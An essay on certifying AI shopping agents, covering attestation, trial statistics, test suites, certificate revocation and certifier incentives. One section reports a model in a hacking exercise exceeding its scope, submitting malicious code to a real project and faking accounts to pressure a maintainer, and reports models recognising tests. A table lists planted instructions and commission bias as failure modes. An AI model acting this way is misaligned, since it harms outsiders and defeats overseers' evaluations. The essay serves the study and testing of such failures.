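| The outcome served the principal | A rating belongs to a real purchase | How often similar purchases suited people | Whether this purchase was the best one for this person |

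Some processors can attest that a program ran by computing a fingerprint of it as it loads and signing that fingerprint with a key built into the chip. A shop can compare the fingerprint with the one on the certificate. But an agent's language model often runs on another company's computers, and the attestation has to cover those too. Otherwise, the fingerprint may belong to a small program that passes every question to an unidentified model.

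Evidence about data is weaker. A signed list of inputs can show that an agent received past grocery orders and no medical records, but the agent could still infer from ten orders of gluten-free bread that somebody has coeliac disease.

Gaps in the evidence compound. In a simple benchmark, Xie multiplies three shares: how much of the claim is covered by evidence about the mandate, the data and the execution. If each share is 90%, the combined coverage is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73% of the claim.

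*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a stronger kind of proof. Before anyone carries out an action, the agent would prove mathematically that the action meets a written condition, if necessary without revealing private details such as the principal's maximum price. But somebody has to write the condition in formal logic, which is easy for "the total is at most $150" but not for "the family will like this bread."

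### When honest agents fail to trade

Even complete proof that both agents followed their rules doesn't guarantee a sale. In Xie's model, a seller promises to leave the buyer a share η of an item's value, so the selling agent offers a price of (1 − η) times its own estimate of that value. The buyer insists on a share σ, so the buying agent accepts at most (1 − σ) times its own estimate.

Suppose both shares are 0.2, the selling agent values the item at $110, and the buying agent values it at $100. The offer is 0.8 × $110 = $88, but the buyer's cap is 0.8 × $100 = $80. The sale fails even though both agents applied the same fairness rule honestly.

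They can trade only if

(1 − η) × seller's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) × buyer's estimate.

Dividing both sides by (1 − η) times the buyer's estimate gives

seller's estimate / buyer's estimate ≤ (1 − σ) / (1 − η).

When the shares are equal, the right-hand side is 1, so the sale fails if the seller's estimate is higher than the buyer's. If each side is equally likely to have the higher estimate, half of all offers fail. In the example, the ratio is 1.1, and the sale would go through if the seller left the buyer 27% or the buyer accepted 12%. If the gap between estimates follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 10%, a buyer who accepted 12% could take about 83% of offers instead of 50%.

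Proof restores trade when it removes the doubt that made the buying agent refuse. Suppose the seller's estimate is $95, so it offers to sell for $76, which is $4 below the buying agent's $80 cap. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the seller ignored its promised pricing rule. Its principal has told it to count dealing with such a seller as a $10 loss, because the seller may overcharge later. The expected loss is therefore $5, which is more than the $4 margin, and the agent refuses. An attestation that the seller's program applied the promised rule removes that expected loss, and the agent buys.

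Proof of the seller's evidence about value can also help a sale go through. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth $100 or $300 to the buyer. The seller's data point to the right value 78% of the time and the buyer's 72% of the time, which are the accuracies Xie uses in one calculation. If both point to $300, the seller's estimate is $256 and the buyer's is $244. With shares of 0.2, the offer is $205 and the cap is $195, so the sale fails. If the seller proves what its data showed, the buying agent can combine that evidence with its own, which raises its estimate to $280 and its cap to $224, and the sale goes through. If the buyer's own data had pointed to $100, the combined estimate would be only $216 and the cap $173, and the sale would still fail.

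No proof can resolve a disagreement over how much of an item's value each side should get. If both agents value an item at $100, a seller that leaves the buyer 10% of that value will ask for $90, but a buyer that wants 20% will pay only $80.

How a proof affects buyers also depends on which fact the seller chooses to prove. Proof that the seller followed a restrained rule protects buyers, but proof that the seller's data showed a high value can justify a high price, as when the cap rose from $195 to $224. Xie concludes that sellers may supply too little proof when it mainly saves buyers from having to check, and too much when it mainly helps sellers charge more.

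Xie also argues that proof can make principals less defensive. In a numerical example, an item is worth $100 or $300 (Xie uses 1 and 3), with an average of $160. Without proof, the seller lets its agent pick the most profitable price and the buyer demands 25% of the value. Some sales fail, and the two sides together gain $132 on average. With proof of restraint, the buyer demands only 5%, every sale goes through, and the average gain rises to the full $160. But the payoffs Xie reports imply that this improvement occurs only if the mistakes and effort caused by a strict mandate cost the buyer between $21.99 and $22.78. The example shows that the effect is possible but gives little reason to think it is common.

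### What 3,000 clean trials show

Attestation can't show that an agent chooses well, so a certifier has to watch it make many choices. If the agent's true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does get through them all, the certifier can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

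If a buying agent completes 3,000 trials without a failure, that supports a failure rate below 0.1%. If the agent makes a million purchases a day, nearly 1,000 of them could still go wrong. Supporting a rate below one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

Short tests provide very little evidence that an agent is reliable. In a worked example in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026), six agents each answer five prompts in an initial evaluation before a company's registry approves them. Even if an agent answers all five perfectly, its failure rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level (using the exact formula, because the 3/n approximation is accurate only for larger n).

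An agent's average failure rate can also be low when its rate for a small group is high. If one household in 100 has a food allergy, 3,000 random orders will include about 30 from such households. Even if the agent makes no mistakes on those 30, the certifier can conclude only that its failure rate for households with allergies is below about 10%. To show a rate below 0.1%, the certifier would need 3,000 failure-free trials on allergies alone. The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 rewordings of one order wouldn't be enough.

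A test that allows no failures will sometimes reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 10,000 orders on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials. A certifier could allow one failure and still support a claimed failure rate of at most 0.1% by running about 4,750 trials. Bad agents can also pass by luck. An agent that fails exactly 0.1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-trial test, but a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A certificate should therefore list every attempt, including those by slightly different versions of the agent.

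### Why real purchases can go worse than tests

This arithmetic assumes that real purchases resemble the trials, but sellers can profit by making them different. Suppose one product description in 1,000 would trick an agent. Descriptions chosen at random would rarely trick it. But a seller with its own copy of the agent could privately test 3,000 descriptions, with a 95% chance of finding one that works, and then show that description to every customer's agent.

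A certifier also can't assume that earlier trials still apply after a model update. Kang and colleagues found that a new model can follow the same rules less reliably than the old one.

The agent may also recognise the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and with the model's cyber safeguards turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says this caused no real-world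 harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that case in a simulation. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even though it usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A certifier therefore can't question an agent instead of running trials.

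The researchers then ran eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended) in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't tell whether the newer models behaved better or were better at recognising the test.

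Suspicion that a scenario is fake can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it stated that its tool results were fabricated. It might not have attacked if it had believed the people were real.

Test recognition seems to be getting more common. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. The company gave little indication of how this changed the model's behaviour, as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Tests are also hard to hide. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that identified the institute by name from inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, despite countermeasures.

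Suppose an agent recognises 90% of its trials as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Only the other 300 of its 3,000 clean trials are then evidence of how it normally behaves, and they support a failure rate below 1% rather than below 0.1%. AISI's findings give certifiers a good reason to check whether a shopping agent chooses differently when it recognises a test. They don't show that it would, because AISI studied hacking exercises and relied heavily on the models' written reasoning.

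### A test suite for reordering groceries

Grocery shopping is a good place to start certifying buying agents because the task is narrow, orders repeat, and households know what they like. A test suite could cover five areas.

| Area | Example trial | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Choice quality | The usual milk is out of stock | The agent picks a substitute the household had ranked as unacceptable |
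| Limits | The basket comes to $151 and the cap is $150 | The agent tries to place the order anyway |
| Manipulation | One pasta sauce gets a fake award or a planted instruction | The agent switches to that sauce |
| Loyalty | Two similar coffees cost the same, but one pays the developer a commission | The agent favours the coffee that pays |
| Records | The shop charges for eggs it didn't deliver | The agent's log shows that the eggs arrived |

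To test how well an agent chooses, the certifier should ask households to rank the possible substitutes before they see what the agent picked. People in Project Deal rarely noticed when a weaker agent had cost them money, so asking households afterwards whether they were satisfied would miss some poor choices. The certifier should also compare the agent with a simple rule, such as repeating last week's order. An agent that can't beat that rule shouldn't get a certificate for choosing groceries.

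If code in the customer's wallet enforces the spending limit, an attestation that this code ran is better evidence than any number of trials. Code can't enforce an allergy restriction in the same way, because it would depend on the shop's ingredient lists. Some trials should therefore leave out an ingredient list to see whether the agent asks the customer or guesses.

In the manipulation trials, the certifier would show the agent the same shelf with and without the seller's trick. Agents sometimes vary their choices even when nothing has changed, so the certifier also needs to repeat the unaltered shelf. If the agent switches sauces 4% of the time with no change and 6% of the time after a fake award appears, the award accounts for about two percentage points of the switching. The trials should include biases researchers have already measured, such as favouring products in certain positions.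 They should also include new attacks by people who can make repeated attempts, as real sellers can.

To test loyalty, the certifier could move the commission from one coffee to the other and see whether the agent's choices follow it. It would take about 1,600 trials in each arrangement to reliably detect a shift from 50% to 55% in how often the agent picks a given coffee. But the developer might have trained the model to prefer certain brands, and moving a commission in a test wouldn't reveal that. The certifier would also need to see the developer's real contracts and compare how the agent treats brands that pay the developer with how it treats similar brands that don't.

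Some trials should be real orders placed through ordinary customers' accounts, because these are the hardest for an agent to recognise as tests. At $60 each, 300 orders would cost $18,000, and the certifier could give the food away. If the agent failed much more often on real orders than on simulated ones, the certifier should give the simulated results little weight.

The certificate should show the five results separately, because an overall score doesn't show how serious the agent's errors are. An agent that scores 95% overall might sometimes pick the wrong biscuits, or it might sometimes order peanuts for a child who is allergic to them.

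### Expiry, retesting and withdrawal

According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), documents that govern AI systems don't specify when their claims stop applying, so people treat them as permanently valid. The paper recommends following DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which some changes require a new assessment and the applicant has to prove that any other change is harmless. It also recommends setting a maximum interval between assessments and naming the person responsible for starting each one.

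*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) gives each banking agent a profile with a period of validity and a machine-readable list of changes that void it. These include a new model that could alter tested behaviour, the removal of an important safeguard, and permission to take more serious actions. Under similar rules, a grocery agent would lose its certificate if its developer replaced its model or let it order medicines, but not if it learned that a household had switched to oat milk. A major change to a shared platform voids the profile of every agent that relies on it, so a certifier might have to retest hundreds of agents at once.

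*Fifty Years* proposes a set date for retesting, but confidence in a certificate could also decline gradually. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) multiplies an agent's certified score by e^(−λt), where t is the time since certification and λ (lambda) sets how fast the score decays. If λ is 0.01 per day and the pass mark is 0.80, an agent that scored 0.90 would need retesting after 12 days. Under this formula the score falls fastest at first, although the paper describes the decay as slow at first and faster later. An agent's results also get worse because someone updates the model, a shop redesigns its pages, or sellers discover new tricks, not because time passes. A fixed expiry date with random spot checks, which the paper also proposes, would be easier to justify.

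For cybersecurity products, *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) proposes replacing the one-off certificate with proof that the product is under continuous attack testing and repair. This approach would suit the manipulation trials, because sellers keep inventing new attacks. But an agent can fail the tests it is enrolled in, so the certificate would also need to give the date and result of the latest round.

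Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposes a full life cycle for certificates and notes that no formal protocol for one exists yet. Each certificate names its auditor and expiry date. The agent needs recertifying if its telemetry, the data it reports while running, departs from what the certificate covers. The proposal also includes a grace period and emergency revocation. A grace period is sensible when a certificate has only expired, so that a household can still get its groceries while the certifier is busy, but it would be dangerous after a seller had found a way to control the agent.

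Telemetry can reveal some problems much faster than testing. If the agent makes a million purchases a day and complaints rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of purchases, the daily count goes from 1,000 to 2,000. Chance alone would rarely move it by more than 100. But this works only for failures that customers notice, and they might not notice if the agent started paying 3% too much.

When there is evidence of a problem, the certifier can suspend the certificate while it investigates or revoke it permanently. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) lists four grounds for doing either: a serious incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds set by regulators. It proposes publishing every revocation in a log that nobody can secretly alter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds more specific warning signs, such as leaked credentials,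 tampered memories and detected prompt injections. It proposes marking withdrawn agents as retired instead of deleting them, so that investigators can still examine their records.

Withdrawing an agent's certificate protects nobody until shops and wallets learn of it. Suppose a faulty update makes 2% of a million daily purchases go wrong, and the certifier suspends the agent at once. If shops refresh their list of valid certificates once a day, up to 20,000 more bad purchases could go through. If they refresh it every hour, the maximum is about 830. *OpenAgenet* (2026) proposes an infrastructure in which software rechecks an agent's status before using it and refuses sensitive requests if the status information is too old. If grocery shops refused all orders in that situation, a fault in the certifier's server could stop a whole city's orders. It would be better to let the agent keep filling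 baskets and have the customer approve each one.

A certifier might also withdraw a certificate wrongly, since a shop that runs a rival agent might report faults that don't exist. Zhang and Xu propose giving developers notice, a chance to fix the problem, and an appeal. In an emergency, the certifier should suspend the agent first and hear the developer's case within days, because a small developer might not survive a month without orders.

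## Who should certify agents, and what would keep certifiers honest?

A good certifier sets difficult tests, reports every failed attempt and withdraws certificates promptly. But the developer that pays for the tests usually wants to pass, and may switch to a more lenient certifier the next year. Shops and customers would prefer a strict certifier, but they can't tell how strict one is without repeating its tests. Privacy seals and pollution audits show that this conflict can make certificates worthless, and that changing who picks and pays the tester can help.

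### Why an honest certifier might reveal very little

An honest certifier can still tell buyers almost nothing. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that a certifier with no competitors may earn the most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard.

Suppose a subscription to a shopping agent is worth between $0 and $100 to a customer, with every value equally likely. Each developer sells one subscription and knows its value, but customers don't, and they assume that an agent without a certificate is worthless. If a certifier published each agent's exact value for a flat fee, a developer would pay only if its agent was worth more than the fee. The most profitable fee would be $50, which half the developers would pay, so the certifier would earn an average of $25 per developer.

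If the certifier instead gave every applicant the same certificate, customers would pay the average value of $50 for any certified agent. Every developer would pay a fee of nearly $50, and the certifier would earn twice as much by revealing nothing. If some agents did more harm than good, the certifier would turn those away and certify the rest without distinguishing between them.

This result depends on the certifier having no rivals, charging everyone the same fee, choosing what to publish and applying its rule honestly. Customers must understand the rule and assume the worst about anyone who doesn't apply. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything.

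Pollrich and Strausz (2023) examined variable fees in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*. If the certifier could charge each developer the full value of its agent, it could publish every value and still earn $50 on average. Regulators dislike fees that rise with the result, because they reward a certifier for inflating its ratings. But requiring flat fees can lead a profit-seeking certifier to publish less. A regulator or standards body could prevent this by deciding what every certificate must show. In the United States, for example, the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives a product's exact energy use and expected cost, while the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, according to *Coarse Grades*.

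### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that certified how sites treated visitors. The best known was TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared TRUSTe's members with the other sites among about half a million of the most popular. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered and checked them for spyware.

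Of the 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) proved untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the sites without one. A customer who knew these figures should have trusted a site less if it had the seal.

The comparison doesn't show that the seal made any site worse. Dubious sites probably had more reason to want a seal, and TRUSTe rarely expelled members. It revoked two certificates in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything. The untrustworthy share of its members rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006, though Edelman had to judge earlier members by their later behaviour.

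TRUSTe (2006) replied to an earlier version of the study that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. TRUSTe's rules also differed from SiteAdvisor's, so a site could follow them and still send people hundreds of emails a week. (Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.) This is a fair defence of TRUSTe's procedures, but visitors who saw the seal probably took it as a sign that the site would treat them well.

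A stricter scheme, BBBOnLine's privacy seal, did better. Only 3 of its 287 members in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, although chance alone would produce a result that good about 7% of the time. BBBOnLine's more detailed checks on applicants contributed to a backlog, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire an auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. An audit often cost less than collecting and testing the samples would have, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator on 473 factories. About half kept the old arrangements. For the others, the researchers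 made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund at a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory, nearly twice the usual price and enough for a proper audit.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

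Duflo and colleagues found that, under the old arrangements, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. For particulates, auditors reported 7% of factories over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The reforms cut false reports by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from recruiting more honest people. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of reductions at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties.

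The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the changes support one another. Random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for testing, and with back-checks alone, auditors still have a reason to be lenient, since they want factories to hire them again.

The study also qualifies Lizzeri's finding about competition, which assumes that competing certifiers never lie. Auditors in Gujarat could lie, and factories could shop around for a cheap and favourable report.

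### What carries over to buying agents

Someone would need the power to impose similar rules on certifiers of buying agents. This could be a regulator, or a card network or group of shops that admitted only certified agents. Back-checks should be easier for software than for factories. A factory's emissions may change before the second visit, but another laboratory can run the same saved version of an agent on the same products and compare failure rates.

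The less often anyone checks a certifier's work, the larger the penalty for cheating must be. Suppose a proper test costs $40,000, which a dishonest certifier could save by inventing the results. If another laboratory repeats 20% of tests and always detects invented results, the penalty must exceed $200,000, because at that amount the expected penalty (0.2 × $200,000) only equals the $40,000 saved. For a certifier that earns $10,000 in profit per certificate, losing its licence would be a large enough penalty only if it expected to issue more than 20 further certificates.

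Shopping is also harder to measure than pollution, because certifiers could reasonably disagree about questions such as whether oat milk is an acceptable substitute for soya. Back-checks won't reveal that a test measures the wrong thing, because both laboratories would get the same misleading result. An outside body could help by using Edelman's method, regularly giving certified and uncertified agents the same shopping tasks and publishing how often each group failed. If the certified agents did no better, the certificate would be worthless, even if the certifier had followed its procedures carefully.

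### Who could do the job?

| Candidate | Expertise | Access | Independence | Power to exclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | High | Complete | None | Only over its own agents |
| Marketplace | High for its own listings | Sees orders on its site | Low if it has a rival agent or sells adverts | High on its own site |
| Payment network | High for fraud | Sees payments, but rarely what the customer wanted | Moderate, since it earns more when agents buy more | High, across many shops |
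| Insurer | Low until it has a history of claims | Can demand it before offering cover | Fairly high, since leniency costs it money | High only where shops or laws require insurance |
| Consumer organisation | High for products | Can buy like any customer | High, unless it sells to developers | Low |
| Licensed private verifier | Potentially high | Whatever its contract or the law allows | Depends on who picks and pays it | Low unless others require its certificate |
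| Public agency | Often short of specialists | Can be complete if the law requires it | High, though politicians may interfere | High |

Marketplaces have the clearest conflict of interest. Amazon sells adverts, runs its own AI agents and has blocked Meta's Muse, so a certificate from Amazon might reflect its business interests as much as the agent's quality. Consumer organisations look much better, but they also need funding. Consumer Reports has shown a prototype in which shopping agents pay for its product ratings, so if it also certified those agents, it would be judging its own customers.

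Insurers have a direct reason to test agents accurately. Suppose an insurer charges 10 cents per grocery order and refunds $60 for each wrong order. If the agent gets 0.1% of orders wrong, refunds cost 6 cents per order and the insurer makes a profit. If the error rate is 1%, refunds cost 60 cents per order and the insurer loses $500,000 on every million orders. But small overpayments that customers don't notice would cost the insurer nothing.

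No candidate does well on every criterion, so splitting the work makes sense. A public agency could decide what certifiers must test and publish, and assign licensed private verifiers to developers at random. Shops and payment networks could refuse uncertified agents. A consumer organisation that sells nothing to developers could make test purchases to check whether certified agents do better than uncertified ones.

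### The case for certifying outcomes

Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, argue for independent certificates based on what AI systems achieve in use. They distinguish responsible AI, which concerns a company's internal processes, from trustworthy AI, whose real-world results outsiders can verify. They think the market fails to reward trustworthy systems because buyers can't tell them from imitations, testing covers models but not what happens when people use them, and nearly all measurements are of harm rather than benefit. They cite a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger practices were likely to be more successful financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. Asking companies to disclose more may not help, because a company that documents its system's faults gives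 material to rivals and lawyers, while a competitor that stays silent does not.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues assessed ten existing instruments, from the EU's AI Act to a technical benchmark. None required evidence that a system benefits anyone, and only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss consumer label, gave the market a strong signal. They propose tiered certificates. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already have, and higher tiers would require more proof of benefit.

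They respond to the objection that companies can't yet measure all this by noting that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records. They see the main task as standardising that evidence and having outsiders verify it. This answer is less convincing for shopping, because a developer's logs record what an agent bought but seldom what the customer would have preferred. Imprecise information about preferences caused most of the shortfall in Anthropic's book swap.

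Law sets a minimum but changes slowly, so certificates can give buyers some guidance in the meantime. This is a reply to another objection, that rules should come from law.

Buyers may also care too little about certificates to change what they choose. Papakonstantinou and colleagues largely accept this, and conclude that purchasing departments, investors, insurers and regulators must act on certificates. They point to SOC 2, a voluntary audit of how companies protect customer data, which spread once large buyers demanded it from suppliers. Individual shoppers can't apply that pressure, so shops and payment networks would probably have to.

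An industry can capture its certifiers, so the proposal recommends public-interest governance, openness about methods and conflicts of interest, and regular checks that different certifiers reach consistent results. It is less detailed on who should choose and pay certifiers, which was central to the reforms in Gujarat.

### Laws and standards at the end of 2026

The main American schemes barely cover shopping. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the state's consumer protection department will run a pilot with up to five private verifiers from October 2027 to March 2031. Each applicant proposes which risks it will check, what level of risk is acceptable and how to measure it. The department can remove a verifier if a model the verifier approved causes the kind of harm its programme was meant to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's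 methods.

The Act covers injury, property damage, privacy and "other harms", so a verifier could propose to test for overspending or biased recommendations, even though the Act doesn't mention purchasing. But developers would have less reason to take part, because they can use the verification as evidence only in private lawsuits over injury or property damage. Verifiers must have policies on independence, but the Act doesn't assign verifiers to developers, set their fees or require anyone to repeat their tests.

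The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual independent audits from 2028, but only for developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. It concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The act could cover an agent that committed theft on that scale without human supervision, but it wouldn't cover ordinary purchasing mistakes, such as buying the wrong headphones.

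Illinois bars developers from tying an auditor's pay to the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer chooses the auditor and can switch to a different one the next year. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report, so the state would find it hard to check the auditor's work.

NIST, the American government's standards agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, focused on security, identity and how agents work with other systems. Such standards could help a shop recognise an agent, but they aren't a test of how well the agent buys.

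AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, links certification of business agents to insurance. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Some purchasing errors could count as reliability failures, but no category specifically covers whether an agent gets its principal a good deal.

### What the reviewer gets to see

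A certifier's conclusion can depend on what the developer shows it. METR, an independent AI evaluator, reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026. The reviews concern catastrophic risks, but a certifier of shopping agents would face the same problem. In March, METR (2026) listed public evidence separately from evidence Anthropic had shared privately, which let readers see what they could check themselves. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which also drew on private material, concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

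Suppose the developer of a shopping agent publishes a report describing 20 wrong orders, all of which its monitoring caught. The developer's private records show another 30 that the monitoring missed. A reviewer who saw only the report would think the monitoring caught every error, and would need the records to learn that it caught 40%.

Other private evidence would include customer complaints, failed internal tests and contracts with sellers that pay commission. A certifier that depends on the developer's goodwill may get less evidence after a harsh review, so a legal right of access, like the one Illinois gives auditors, is safer. The certificate should also list what the certifier asked for and didn't receive. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, includes a similar statement that the redactions removed nothing important to METR's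 conclusions, except where noted.

### Keeping small developers in the market

Thorough testing could shut out small developers. Suppose a certificate costs $100,000 a year. This adds 1 cent to each purchase for an agent that makes 10 million a year, but $5 for a new agent that makes 20,000, which is more than many people would pay for help with a grocery order. Large developers might therefore support expensive requirements.

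Going without a certificate could be just as damaging. Once most good agents have one, customers may assume agents without one are bad, even if some couldn't afford the test. Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that certification can collapse the market for uncertified products and lower overall welfare. Most of the harm in their analysis comes from this effect on the market, not from the direct cost of certification.

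Charging by volume would help. If the developers of both agents in the example paid 2 cents per purchase into a central fund, they would raise $200,400, enough to test both agents. The small developer would pay $400. The large one would pay $200,000, twice as much as before, and would presumably object. The fund would also stop both developers from choosing and paying their own testers. Cheap tests might attract careless applications, so the fund could require a deposit that developers lose if their agent fails badly.

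Narrow certificates would also cost less. A new developer could start with a certificate for groceries under $150 and add electronics later. Shops could accept uncertified agents for small orders that the customer approves in person, which would let a developer build a record before paying for its first certificate.
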